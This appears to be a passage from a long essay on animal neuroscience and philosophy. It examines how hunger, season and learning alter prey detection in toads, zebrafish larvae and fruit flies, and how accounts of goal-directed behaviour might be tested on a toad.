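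According to Laberge and Roth, Veenman and colleagues suggested in 1989 that the frog's striatum determines which actions are possible in response to a stimulus, while the pallium selects among them. If so, the pallium would be the better place to look for a goal. Removing the dorsal pallium has only a small effect, which suggests that this region does not play a large role in ordinary hunting, but that result does not rule out a role for the medial pallium, which is involved in learning. Laberge and Roth also note striking similarities between the amphibian forebrain and the pathways that support goal-directed behaviour in mammals. These similarities are a good reason to test amphibians for such behaviour, but they do not show that amphibians have it.

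### Dopamine and two ways of hunting

A drug experiment shows that the parts of prey-catching can change in opposite directions, whereas talk of a single gate suggests that the whole behaviour is either on or off. In *Apomorphine Alters Prey-Catching Patterns in the Common Toad* (1999), Glagow and Ewert injected toads with apomorphine, which activates receptors for the signalling chemical dopamine. As the dose increased, the toads turned towards a wormlike strip less but snapped at it more. At 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, turning had mostly stopped and snapping was at its peak. Toads that had pursued prey before now sat motionless and snapped when it came within reach.

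To find out which parts of the brain were involved, Glagow and Ewert injected toads with a radioactive form of sugar, which builds up where nerve tissue uses more energy. They compared 11 untreated toads with 13 toads given apomorphine while a strip moved lengthwise around them for 45 minutes, with short breaks. Another 10 toads received the drug, saw a broadside strip and snapped at it only occasionally. Two smaller control groups, one with the drug and one without, saw nothing moving.

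In the toads given apomorphine, the ventral striatum and the middle layers of the tectum took up less sugar, and the pretectum took up more. The loop would produce this pattern if the striatum became less active, because the pretectum would be inhibited less and would inhibit the tectum more. Most of the changes in the telencephalon also appeared in the controls that saw nothing moving, so they came from the drug, not from differences in what the toads saw or did.

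However, the experiment does not test the loop in isolation. Apomorphine also increases the signals from the retina, and the pretectum contains its own dopamine cells, so activity in the pretectum could have risen without any change in the striatum. Sugar uptake reflects total activity over the whole session, and a rise in uptake does not always mean more excitation.

The increase in snapping needs a separate explanation, since weaker output from the tectum should reduce it. Turning and snapping depend on different pathways from the tectum to the hindbrain. Glagow and Ewert suggest that the reduced output is too weak to start a turn but still enough for a snap, because the drug acts elsewhere in the brain to make the snapping circuit easier to trigger.

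Glagow and Ewert also suggest that dopamine may help set the balance between hunting and waiting in undrugged animals. A toad that hunts can reach more prey but exposes itself to predators. A toad that waits can stay hidden, but it must snap readily at whatever comes near, so it catches more things that are not prey. Common toads tend to hunt and water frogs tend to wait, and an individual might switch between the two as conditions change. Both strategies can provide food, so a change in how often a toad turns is poor evidence that its goal has changed. If Glagow and Ewert had counted only turns, the drug would have seemed to reduce the toads' interest in prey. If they had counted only snaps, it would have seemed to increase it.

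## How hunger and season change the detector's response

A toad's readiness to hunt also depends on when it last ate and on the time of year. Common toads hibernate in winter, mate in spring and hunt in summer, and they do not feed while mating. Ewert reports recordings from T5.2 neurons in toads that had eaten their fill during the hunting season and in toads that had empty stomachs during the mating season. In both groups, the neurons responded extremely weakly to moving objects.

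An empty stomach is therefore not enough to make these neurons fire strongly, and neither is the right season. The toad needs both.

### Sated toads and toads in spring

T5.2 neurons in a sated toad, like those in an inattentive toad, still fire more for a lengthwise strip than for a broadside one, although neither response is strong enough to start a hunt. There is less evidence that this preference persists in spring, when prey-selective neurons respond weakly or not at all, because a preference can't be measured in a neuron that doesn't fire.

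The detector may fire weakly for different reasons in sated toads and inattentive toads, though descriptions of these experiments sometimes treat both as toads that lack the motivation to hunt. Satiety is a bodily state that follows a meal, whereas a toad can be inattentive and hungry at the same time. Stimulating the striatum made inattentive toads respond to prey, but this does not show that it would do the same for sated toads.

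Spring seems to weaken the responses of some cells and spare others, so the weak firing does not come from a general dulling of the toad's vision. T4 neurons, which lie deeper in the tectum and collect signals from the whole visual field of one or both eyes, are very sensitive at this time. They fire when an experimenter moves a finger ten metres away. Some wide-field neurons also receive signals from the skin, so a touch or a vibration in the ground makes them fire more readily.

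### Changing priorities

Toads also rank their behaviours differently at different times of year. In the hunting season, if a toad sees a predator and prey together, escape takes priority over feeding. In the mating season, approaching a mate takes priority over both. Large, swollen bodies attract males because they look like females full of eggs, and a male that cannot find a female may clasp a floating piece of bark instead. In summer, a large moving object would make the same toad duck or flee.

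The sight of a predator strengthens the pretectum's inhibition of the tectum, which may explain the summer ranking without any change in motivation. This inhibition does not explain the spring ranking, because the toad's response to large objects has reversed.

The recordings show that hunger and season, which arise outside the detector, change how it fires. Motivation therefore affects the detector's response to what is in front of the toad, as well as what the toad then does.

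Physiologists know less about how hunger and season produce these changes. Ewert's diagram of the system includes connections to the T5.2 neurons from circuits for feeding and mating motivation, but he says he infers these connections from indirect data, including the weak responses after a meal. Those responses show that a meal affects the neurons, but not whether it acts on them directly, on the cells that excite them, or on the pretectal cells that inhibit them.

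Hormones could be one way that hunger changes the detector's response. Carr (2015), in *I'll take the low road*, reviews how visual pathways control fear and concludes that stress hormones and related signalling molecules appear to influence how the optic tectum turns visual signals into movement. The review is about responses to threats, so it only makes a hormonal effect of hunger plausible.

### Gain and threshold

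A simple model shows what the recordings from sated toads can and cannot settle. Let *f*(*x*) be the neuron's response to object *x* when the toad is fully ready to hunt, and let *g*(*s*) be a gain that depends on the toad's internal state *s*. The neuron's firing is then

*R* = *g*(*s*) × *f*(*x*),

and the toad turns if *R* exceeds a threshold. Suppose that *f* is 40 for a lengthwise strip and 4 for a broadside one, that *g* is 1 in a hungry toad and 0.2 in a sated one, and that the threshold is 15. These numbers are invented.

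In a rival model, the gate comes after the detector. Once the toad has eaten, the neuron fires as strongly as before, but the threshold rises from 15 to 50.

| Toad and object | Firing / threshold, gain model | Firing / threshold, later gate | Does the toad turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, lengthwise strip | 40 / 15 | 40 / 15 | Yes |
| Hungry, broadside strip | 4 / 15 | 4 / 15 | No |
| Sated, lengthwise strip | 8 / 15 | 40 / 50 | No |
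| Sated, broadside strip | 0.8 / 15 | 4 / 50 | No |

Both models predict the same behaviour here, and testing the toad with different objects would not help much to tell them apart. The condition *g* × *f* > 15 is the same as *f* > 15/*g*, so any change in gain can be matched by a change in threshold that makes the toad accept and refuse the same objects. For example, a gain of 0.2 is equivalent to a threshold of 75.

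The recordings favour the gain model. T5.2 neurons fire less strongly in a sated toad than in a hungry one. If hunger acted only on a later threshold, they would fire equally strongly in both. Satiety could also raise the threshold.

Satiety might subtract from the response rather than multiply it, since either could weaken firing and leave the preference intact. If a meal took 32 off every response, with a minimum of zero, the lengthwise strip would still produce a response of 8 and the broadside strip would produce none. Subtraction is a serious possibility because the striatal loop would work by changing the amount of inhibition. An object of middling appeal would distinguish the two. If its *f* is 20, the sated toad's response would be 4 under multiplication and zero under subtraction. The decisive experiment would measure one neuron's responses to a series of shapes before and after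 a meal.

Either way, a response of 8 could come from a sated toad looking at a very wormlike object or from a hungry toad looking at a slightly wormlike one. Ewert used the neuron's firing to measure how preylike an object is, which works only while the toad's state stays the same.

### Moving the boundary of prey

Motivation can also change how a toad categorizes an object. The gain model explains part of this. If starvation raised *g* to 4, the broadside strip would produce a response of 16, and the toad would start to chase it. A starving toad could therefore snap at unpromising objects without any change in its neurons' tuning.

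A single gain multiplies every response by the same factor, so it cannot reverse an order of preference or turn avoidance into approach. Lowering the gain of a male toad's prey detectors in spring would make him ignore worms but would not make him embrace a piece of bark. To produce that embrace, the season must also strengthen another detector, change the tuning of some cells or alter the readout. If some T5.1 neurons do help males to recognise mates, the season could favour one group of cells over another.

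### Hunger in young zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent, so researchers can watch many of their neurons at once. They live on their yolk until about six days after fertilisation and must then hunt. In *Feeding State Modulates Behavioral Choice and Processing of Prey Stimuli*, Filosa, Barker and colleagues (2016) fed one group of larvae from the sixth day, left another unfed, and tested both on the seventh.

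Each larva swam above a screen that showed black circles of various sizes in motion. An observer who did not know which larvae had eaten noted whether they swam towards a circle, swam away or did neither. The researchers then calculated a valence index:

(approaches − avoidances) / (approaches + avoidances).

A larva that approached eight circles and avoided two would score 0.6. Unfed larvae pursued small circles more and fled from them less than fed larvae did. They were also less likely to flee from circles about 10 degrees wide, which are too large to be food.

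The fed larvae swam away from small circles more often, so they had not simply lost interest in them. Turning down a prey detector could have this effect only if something else was already driving the fish away. Suppose a circle excites an approach circuit to a level of 10 and an avoidance circuit to a level of 6, and the stronger circuit controls the fish's response. If a meal halves the approach circuit's level to 5, the fish flees. Changing the gain of one of two competing circuits can therefore move the boundary between prey and threat, even if every neuron keeps its tuning.

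Filosa and colleagues next measured activity in the tectum, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They summarised each neuron's preference as the average size of the circles that excited it, weighted by how strongly it responded to each. For example, a neuron that responded three times as strongly to a 5-degree circle as to a 25-degree one, and to nothing else, would score (3 × 5 + 1 × 25) / 4 = 10 degrees.

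In unfed larvae, the scores shifted towards small sizes. If the neurons were independent, chance alone would almost never produce such a difference (p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶). But neurons from the same fish are not fully independent, so the p-value overstates the certainty of the result. It also doesn't measure the size of the shift. The smell of food did not account for the difference. The researchers also found no effect of feeding on the retinal axons that enter the tectum, so hunger seems to act after the retina, although they could have missed a change in a small group of specialised retinal cells.

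A population's preference can shift in three ways. Individual neurons may change their tuning, more neurons that prefer small objects may become active, or neurons that prefer large objects may become inactive. To distinguish between these, the researchers used fluoxetine, an antidepressant that strengthens serotonin signalling and makes fed larvae behave like hungry ones. They imaged the same neurons in 13 larvae before the drug and about four hours after it, with 9 untreated larvae as controls.

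Neurons that were active both times kept their tuning. The drug also activated previously silent neurons, and more of these preferred small circles than did the neurons that dropped out, though the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.05). The tectum as a whole can therefore become more responsive to prey without any one neuron changing what it prefers. This can still fit the gain model, because a neuron with very low gain would look silent. But the experiment used a drug in place of hunger, so it shows only how hunger could work.

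Other experiments suggested how feeding could affect the tectum. Fed larvae had more of the stress hormone cortisol than unfed ones, and their serotonin neurons were less active. Unfed larvae behaved as if fed when they had a mutation that made their stress-hormone system overactive, or when the researchers had destroyed their serotonin neurons. Filosa and colleagues propose that a meal activates the stress-hormone system, which makes the serotonin neurons less active, and that the loss of serotonin makes the tectum less responsive to small objects. Toads may not use the same chemicals in the same way, but the zebrafish experiments show that hunger can affect the neurons that process the sight of prey.

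### From the sight of prey to hunger

Prey can affect an animal's internal state, but in the gain model that state is already set when the prey appears. Muto, Lal and colleagues (2017), in *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, studied part of the zebrafish hypothalamus that helps control feeding. They put larvae that had never eaten in a chamber with paramecia, single-celled organisms that young zebrafish hunt, and measured the brightness of an activity-sensitive protein in this region.

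The brightness rose to 1.3 times its resting level as a paramecium approached, to 1.7 times just before the capture movement, and to almost 3.5 times after a capture. A moving spot on a screen also produced a response, so the larvae did not need to smell or taste prey to respond. They had never fed, so they could not have learned to associate the sight with food.

Some of the signals to the hypothalamus come from prey-responsive cells in the pretectum. When Muto and colleagues destroyed these cells on both sides of a zebrafish larva's brain, the larva stopped catching prey and its hypothalamus responded much less. In toads, the pretectum inhibits prey-catching. Muto and colleagues suggest that the experiments involved different cells or that the region has evolved different functions in the two animals.

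A toxin that silenced hypothalamic neurons reduced the number of paramecia the larvae ate but had no clear effect on how often they converged their eyes, which they do at the start of a hunt. The hypothalamic activity may therefore sustain a hunt more than start it, although the toxin may also have been too weak to affect eye convergence. All the larvae were unfed, so the experiment could not show how a meal changes the activity. Still, if the activity reflects a drive to feed, the sight of prey raises the drive that helps determine the response to prey, which means that *s* partly depends on *x* in the model.

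Zebrafish also have a gate after the detector, at least for moment-to-moment decisions. In Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco's *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* (2019), larvae watched preylike spots and sometimes began to hunt them. One set of neurons responded to the spots and showed little movement-related activity. Another responded only weakly to the spots but became active when a hunt began. Stimulating a single pretectal neuron in the region where the second set is concentrated could start a whole hunting sequence without prey present.

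A larva that sees a spot and stays put may thus have an active prey detector but an inactive hunting circuit. Such a larva resembles the inattentive toad more than the sated one. This does not conflict with the effect of feeding on the tectum, because hunger could change over hours how strongly the visual neurons respond, while another process determines whether a particular spot triggers a hunt.

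### Courting and fighting flies

Male fruit flies provide the clearest case of a temporary state changing a visual detector's gain. P1 neurons, found only in males, promote courtship. Once a male begins to court, he follows the female closely using LC10a visual neurons, which respond to moving objects about the size of a nearby fly.

In 2021, Tom Hindmarsh Sten and his colleagues recorded neural activity in male fruit flies as they courted a dot on a screen. Rockefeller University's *Identifying the spark of desire in fruit flies* reports that the males ignored a dot that only moved back and forth. When the dot also seemed to come closer and move away, as a real female would, P1 neurons became active and the males ran after it. During the chase, LC10a neurons responded much more strongly to the moving target. Artificially activating P1 neurons also made LC10a neurons more sensitive, so the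 increase was not just due to the male's running.

Related neurons called LC10c showed no such increase. The male's courtship state therefore raises the gain of one visual pathway, not his whole visual system. Spring similarly weakens the responses of a toad's T5.2 neurons but not those of its wide-field neurons.

Later work on aggressive females identified the connections that can produce such effects. In *Social state alters vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila*, Schretter, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2024) started from a map of the connections in a female fly's brain. They focused on aIPg, a group of about a dozen cells that puts females into an aggressive state, and found that these cells can alter the flow of visual signals at three places.

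| Mechanism | Where it acts | Does the detector itself fire more? |
|---|---|---|
| The aggression cells excite the same targets as the detector | After the detector | Not necessarily |
| They reduce inhibition of the detector's input branches | Before the detector fires | Yes |
| They release the output of LC10a and block that of LC10c | At the ends of the detectors' axons | Not necessarily |

The fly therefore seems to use both a change in gain and a later gate, rather than only one. The switch at the axon endings is especially hard to detect by recording from a neuron's cell body, because the cell could fire exactly as before while the endings passed on a larger or smaller share of its signal.

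The map suggested these mechanisms, and Schretter and colleagues tested parts of each by switching cells on and off. Activating the neuron that blocks LC10a's output made females less aggressive. Silencing LC10a had the same effect, but silencing two other types of neuron that respond to small moving objects caused no lasting drop in aggression. The switch also seems to work in males. When a male began to court, activity rose in the neuron that blocks LC10c and fell in the one that blocks LC10a.

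Tinbergen's stickleback experiments did not show whether one detector can serve both courtship and attack. In flies, one type of detector, the LC10a neuron, helps males pursue mates and females attack rivals. Finding it therefore does not show whether a fly is trying to mate or fight.

Courtship also affects a fly's response to danger. In *Mating proximity blinds threat perception* (2024), a visual threat made males stop courting unless the researchers had blocked the output of LC16, a type of visual neuron. As courtship advances, dopamine signals reduce the response to threats, and the male becomes less likely to stop. The toad's suppression of escape in spring looks similar, but it lasts for a season rather than a single courtship and may work quite differently.

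P1 neurons set the state that a fly's detectors serve, but a recent comparison of two species complicates the idea that the fly's goal is found in these neurons. In the common laboratory species, *Drosophila melanogaster*, briefly activating P1 neurons is enough to start persistent courtship. *Ecological cues orchestrate concerted courtship in a Drosophila host specialist* (2025) reports that in *Drosophila erecta* the same treatment produced only short bouts, after which the males ignored the female again. If the air smelled of food, they kept courting. P1 neurons promote courtship in both species, but in *Drosophila erecta* its duration also depends on a smell that comes from neither the female nor the male.

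## How learning changes what counts as prey

Hunger and season change a toad's response to prey only for a while. Experience can also change what a toad hunts, by adding objects or removing them.

### Feeding by hand

An untrained toad avoids large moving objects, including human hands. In one series of experiments, an experimenter offered toads a mealworm by hand once a week for two weeks, so that they saw the worm and the hand together. Afterwards the toads treated moving hands and other large moving objects as prey.

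Ewert reports that feeding toads mealworms by hand impairs their usual preference for some shapes over others. The toads therefore learned more than the training required. A toad that had learned only that hands come with mealworms would still ignore a broadside strip of cardboard.

After toads had caught prey in the presence of cineole, a strong-smelling plant oil, the smell made them hunt a wider range of shapes. They were then about as unselective as hand-fed toads or toads with pretectal damage.

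These results limit what we can conclude from the close match between T5.2 neurons and the toad's behaviour. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, measured how often 20 toads turned towards strips of different lengths and correlated this with the firing of six classes of neuron. A correlation of 1 would mean a class's firing followed the turning perfectly.

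| Class of neuron | Correlation with turning, lengthwise strips | Correlation with turning, broadside strips |
|---|---|---|
| R2 (retina) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| TH3 (pretectum) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5.1 (tectum) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5.2 (tectum) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

T5.2 neurons matched best, but Ewert and colleagues say that a toad's usual response to prey can change with the season or with learning. For learning, they cite experiments by Brzoska and Schneider in which sights and sounds modified prey-catching.

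Suppose hand-feeding has trained a toad to turn towards a broadside strip. If its T5.2 neurons still barely fire at the strip, their firing no longer indicates what the toad treats as prey. If they fire strongly, training has changed their tuning. Recordings from the same neurons before and after training would show which has happened.

### The pallium

The change depends on the posterior ventromedial pallium, a part of the medial pallium at the back of the forebrain. When hand-fed toads hunted large objects they used to avoid, this region used more energy, as measured with radioactive sugar. That alone is weak evidence, because the extra activity could be a result of hunting large objects rather than its cause.

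Lesions provide a better test. Ewert, Dinges and Finkenstädt published the main study in 1994 (listed in *Original Papers on Toad Vision*). After damage to this part of the pallium, trained toads lost what they had learned and went back to the preferences of untrained toads.

After the lesion, the toads kept hunting, unlike toads with damage to the striatum, and immediately became selective again. Toads with pretectal damage were still not fully selective after ten days. The circuit behind the original preference had therefore probably survived the training, and the pallium had been overriding it. If training had rewired the tectum itself, we would not expect the old preference to return so quickly.

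The lesion does not show that the pallium stores the memory, because damage would have the same effect if the pallium only passed on a signal from a memory stored elsewhere.

Ewert proposes a route by which the pallium could affect the tectum, which he labels a working hypothesis:

1. The anterior thalamus receives signals from the eye and passes signals about the worm and the hand to the pallium.
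2. Because these signals arrive together, some pallial neurons become more sensitive. After training, the sight of either the worm or the hand can activate them.
3. The pallial neurons act through the anterior thalamus to reduce the activity of TH3 neurons in the pretectum.
4. The TH3 neurons then inhibit T5.2 neurons less, so the toad hunts objects that it would otherwise have ignored or avoided.

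In the third step, the pallium might either excite thalamic cells that inhibit the pretectum or inhibit thalamic cells that excite the pretectum. The results of the lesion and radioactive sugar experiments fit both possibilities.

The earlier formula for a T5.2 neuron's firing can show what the hypothesis implies. If *P* is the reduction that the pallium causes, the firing becomes

max(0, *E* − max(0, *V* − *S* − *P*)).

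In the earlier example with invented numbers, the broadside strip had *E* = 4 and *V* = 14, and an active striatum supplied *S* = 6. This left an inhibition of 8, so the neuron did not fire. If training raises *P* from 0 to 8, the inhibition disappears and the neuron fires at 4, which is enough to make the toad turn. The neuron's response to the lengthwise strip rises only from 8 to 10. The neuron has become less selective even though its own connections are unchanged. This mechanism would also explain why hand-feeding affects the response to so many objects, since TH3 neurons respond to large objects in general.

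None of the four steps requires the toad to eat the mealworm. The hypothesis therefore implies that toads would learn just as well if they saw the worm and the hand together but never got the worm. If they learn only when they are fed, the hypothesis needs to include another signal that carries information about food to the pallium.

### Habituation

Toads can also stop responding to an object they used to hunt. Wang and Ewert (1992), in *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, studied this with cardboard dummies that circled the toad, as in Ewert's tests of shape. Most of the dummies were 20 mm long and 5 mm high, and all moved lengthwise. The toad turned to follow the dummy less and less often, a process called habituation. Wang and Ewert counted a toad as habituated when it turned fewer than three times in a minute. Toads usually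 took 40 to 60 minutes to reach that point.

A mechanism beneath the floor then swapped the dummy for a different one, out of the toad's sight. If the toad started turning again, it could tell the two dummies apart. Wang and Ewert tested each pair with ten toads in one order and ten in the other.

The order in which a toad sees two dummies can strongly affect its response to the second. In earlier experiments, Ewert and Kehl ranked eight black patterns of the same length and height. A higher-ranked pattern could restore the response of a toad habituated to a lower-ranked one, but not the other way round. Before habituation, toads hunted all eight about equally. Novelty alone therefore doesn't restore the response, and a toad that ignores the second dummy may still be able to tell it from the first.

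Wang and Ewert used these experiments to test a computer model of how toads tell such patterns apart. The model correctly predicted that two triangles would swap places in the ranking if shown in white on black. It also predicted that halving the size of the dummies would reverse the order of another pair, but the toads kept their original preference.

If a toad stops hunting one dummy but hunts a new one at once, it can't have stopped because it was tired or unmotivated. Its T5.2 neurons probably hadn't stopped responding to strips of that size and shape either, because the new dummy had the same length and height. Wang and Ewert think one system distinguishes the dummies' patterns and a separate one assigns objects to the broad category of prey. Their model places the first system in the anterior thalamus.

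Lesions to the ventromedial pallium abolish habituation, so this region helps toads learn to ignore familiar things as well as to hunt new ones.

A toad may habituate to an object without learning that it isn't prey. Toads habituate even to real prey if it keeps moving in the same place, and respond again when it appears somewhere else. Habituation also fades, partly within 5 to 10 minutes and partly over as long as a day.

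### Stinging prey

Toads also learn to refuse prey that hurts them. In 1962, Brower and Brower tested toads with honeybees and with droneflies, which look like honeybees but have no sting. Toads that had learned to refuse honeybees also tended to refuse droneflies, while toads without this experience ate them more readily. Since droneflies are harmless, the experienced toads must have refused them because they resemble bees.

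This learning makes a toad more selective, whereas hand-feeding makes it less so. A bee is still the kind of small moving object that toads hunt, so the toad must use further information to refuse it. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the toad's T5.2 neurons still respond to the bee.

### Zebrafish with experience of live prey

In *Experience, circuit dynamics, and forebrain recruitment in larval zebrafish prey capture*, Oldfield, Grossrubatscher and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of experience on visual areas and on the rest of the brain. They fed some larvae live paramecia on the fifth and sixth days after fertilisation, and fed their siblings dry flakes. On the seventh day they gave both groups paramecia.

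Experience of live prey made fish readier to hunt but no more skilful. With 51 fish in each group, the experienced fish started more pursuits and caught more paramecia, but once a pursuit had begun, they were no more likely to attempt a capture or to succeed when they did. They also responded more to a black dot on a screen, although it looked and moved quite differently from a paramecium.

A difference in hunger could have produced the same result, so Oldfield and colleagues also tested both groups with flakes. This time the fish raised on flakes more often converged their eyes to hunt than the other group did. Each group responded more to the food it knew, which a general difference in hunger would not explain.

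To see what had changed in the brain, the researchers held larvae still in agar, with their eyes and tails free, and recorded brain activity while a paramecium swam in front of them. The pretectum and tectum represented the paramecium's position equally well in both groups, and bursts of activity in the pretectum were equally frequent and strong. But in experienced fish, these bursts were more likely to lead to a hunt.

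The clearest difference between experienced and inexperienced fish was in the forebrain. When a burst in the pretectum led to a hunt, activity rose more in experienced fish in the telencephalon and the habenula, a small forebrain structure that receives signals from the telencephalon. Activity in the tectum also predicted later activity in the telencephalon better in experienced fish. However, the strength of this link did not predict how often a fish hunted, so the evidence that the link causes the extra hunting is weak.

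The researchers therefore destroyed cells in the habenula, using fish whose habenular cells made an enzyme that turns a harmless drug into a poison. Experienced fish then hunted less and ate fewer paramecia. The drug did not significantly affect hunting in experienced fish without the enzyme, and destroying the cells did not reduce how much inexperienced fish ate. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the habenula is required specifically for fish to benefit from experience.

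The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't fully establish it. Detecting an effect in experienced fish but not in inexperienced fish doesn't by itself show that the two groups differ. The enzyme was also present in a few cells involved in smell, although larvae hunt mainly by sight. The recordings covered only one layer of the brain at low magnification, so they could have missed changes in a small number of visual neurons.

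Oldfield and colleagues suggest that the forebrain helps turn the sight of prey into a signal to hunt or hold back. If so, experience in these fish acts mainly after prey is detected, whereas feeding affects how the tectum itself responds to prey. The toad's pallium seems to work differently, since Ewert hypothesizes that it changes how the prey detectors themselves respond.

### The inherited preference

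Attention and hunger mainly affect whether a toad acts on a cue, while learning can change which cues it acts on. The distinction isn't sharp, because a starving toad may accept less promising objects, and a smell can make a trained toad less selective. But to predict whether a toad will flee from a hand or snap at it, we need to know how people have fed it. The difference between these responses depends on the pallium, several connections away from the T5.2 neurons, so studying those neurons in untrained toads would not reveal it.

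One could reply that the detector still holds the toad's inherited default, and that learning only adds exceptions. The evidence for a default is good. Young toads prefer wormlike shapes before they have ever hunted, and trained toads return to this preference after a pallial lesion. Ewert suggests that evolution fixed the relevant connections because objects with their long side across their direction of movement often proved harmful, though learning can still adjust the connections' effect.

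The toad's default choice of prey involves more than the T5.2 neurons, because their selectivity depends on inhibition from the pretectum. This default also applies only to toads that are untrained or lack part of the pallium, whereas a hand-fed toad with an intact brain chooses prey differently.

A toad's inherited preference for wormlike shapes determines what it hunts by default, but doesn't show whether it has a goal. The toad could have been after food all along and learned that hands are another sign of food. It could also have behaved the same way without any goal, if training had merely weakened the inhibition that stopped it from snapping at large objects.

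## Tests for a goal, applied to the toad

We can test whether a hand-fed toad had food as its goal all along only if our account of goals implies that a toad with a goal would behave differently from one without. Engineers, philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts. Some are broad enough to apply to a torpedo, while others are so strict that few animals qualify.

### Accounts of what a goal is

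One influential account of goals came out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which a system stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that steers towards its target has a goal, but a clock does not because its movement leads to no particular final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

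Much purposeful behaviour, on this account, works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides the next action. Suppose prey appears 40 degrees to a toad's left and the toad turns by 30 degrees. A second turn can correct the remaining error of 10 degrees. A toad's hunt works roughly like this from one movement to the next, because the toad responds each time to the prey's new position. The snap is different, and Rosenblueth and colleagues give a frog's strike at a fly as an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is probably too fast for new signals from the eye to correct it.

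Feedback shows what a toad is homing in on, which may not be its goal. In Ewert's experiments, the signals that guide the toad come from cardboard. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, raises the related problem that a salmon can head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up and cannot send back signals. He also argues that a system's actual behaviour usually fits many different goals. He thinks that if goal-directedness is a real property of living things, its most promising basis is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Otherwise, people may be projecting goals onto nature.

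The zoologist David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system that people tend to confuse. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches the goal, but its surroundings largely determine whether it gets there. A goal-seeking system tends towards an end state without representing it, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. A goal-directed system contains an explicit representation of the end state that guides its behaviour.

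McFarland doubted that the last category was of much use. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate with the philosopher Alan Montefiore and colleagues, he questions whether scientists need the concept of goal-directed behaviour to study animals at all. Montefiore replies that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without it. According to Okasha, McFarland even called people's belief in their own goal-directedness a delusion that natural selection has given them.

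Psychologists who study learning use a criterion they can test in the laboratory. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* traces it to Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*. An action is goal-directed only if it depends on the current value of its outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. A rat that presses a lever for food should press less if the food becomes unattractive or starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses. If it presses as much as before, it is acting out of habit. Okasha finds the second requirement too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which of its actions cause which rewards.

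The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. As Okasha explains, Dennett thinks we should ask only whether it is useful to treat an animal as having beliefs and desires. On this view, the toad has the goal of getting food if that assumption predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. The assumption works well in a wood, where it covers the turning, the approach and the snap in one short description. With cardboard, it works only if we add that the toad mistakes cardboard for food, and we need to know how the toad's detectors work to predict when it will make this mistake.

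### Four tests

The accounts differ, but they suggest several of the same experiments. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose views Okasha also describes, thought that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and stays on course despite disturbances. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint. Together with the learning theorists' criterion, these ideas lead to four questions about a toad:

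1. If something blocks the usual way to the outcome, does the toad find another way?
2. If the outcome loses its value, does the toad do less to get it?
3. Does the toad stop when it gets the outcome, or when it loses the cue?
4. If the cue vanishes before the toad has the outcome, does the toad carry on?

### A fence in the way

A toad that sees prey moving behind a see-through fence may walk round the end of the fence instead of straight at the prey. This seems to clearly pass the first test, since the toad leaves the direct line to its prey in order to reach it.

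David Ingle suggested a simpler explanation. TH10 neurons in the pretectum respond to large stationary objects, and Ingle proposed that they inhibit T5.2 neurons in the part of the tectal map that the fence covers. Cells that represent the area just beyond the fence's edge are not inhibited, and they start a turn toward that area.

This could produce a detour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worm straight ahead produces 10 units of activity at the centre of the map, 6 units at 10 degrees to either side and 2 units at 20 degrees. If the fence suppresses everything from 20 degrees left to 5 degrees right, the strongest remaining activity is at 10 degrees right. The toad therefore turns right, past the nearer end of the fence, without comparing routes or working out where the turn will lead.

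Lesion results fit this explanation. Toads with pretectal damage collide with the fence, while toads without a tectum do not approach prey but can still walk round a barrier. A detour therefore seems to combine an attraction to prey with a separate avoidance of obstacles. However, a toad that planned its route would also need to detect the fence, so the collisions do not rule out planning.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* show that a detour isn't reliable evidence of planning. They scan the terrain before setting off and go round obstacles even when this takes their prey out of sight, but Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by a rule of thumb that depends on whether it can see horizontal lines, and the rule usually leads it to the prey by the most direct route.

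Thomas Collett posed the same alternative for toads in the title of a 1983 chapter, "Do toads follow rules or make plans?", which *Networks with evolutionary potential* cites. One way to find out is to hide the prey once the toad has set off. In Ingle's explanation, the turn depends on activity that the prey produces, so a toad that still went round the fence and then turned towards the hidden prey would need at least a memory of the prey's location.

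Even that result would be evidence about the toad's route more than about the outcome it pursues. A toad could remember the position of a small moving object and pursue it without representing it as food. Comparing worms with cardboard behind the fence would be more informative, particularly if the toad had already caught the cardboard several times and found it inedible. If it still made the detour as readily for cardboard, it would be using its flexibility to pursue a cue.

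### Satiety and devaluation

Toads stop hunting once they are sated, when food is worth less to them. This does not show that they pass the second test, because a full stomach changes much more than the value of one outcome.

Experiments with rats use a stronger test. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical design. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it wants of one reward, which makes that reward less attractive. In the test, the rat can press or pull but gets neither reward, so it can't discover during the test that one of them has become less enjoyable. If it cuts back mainly on the action that used to produce the devalued reward, its choice must depend on what it has learned about that action's outcome. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*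 gives the same criterion, a selective drop in responding for the devalued outcome.

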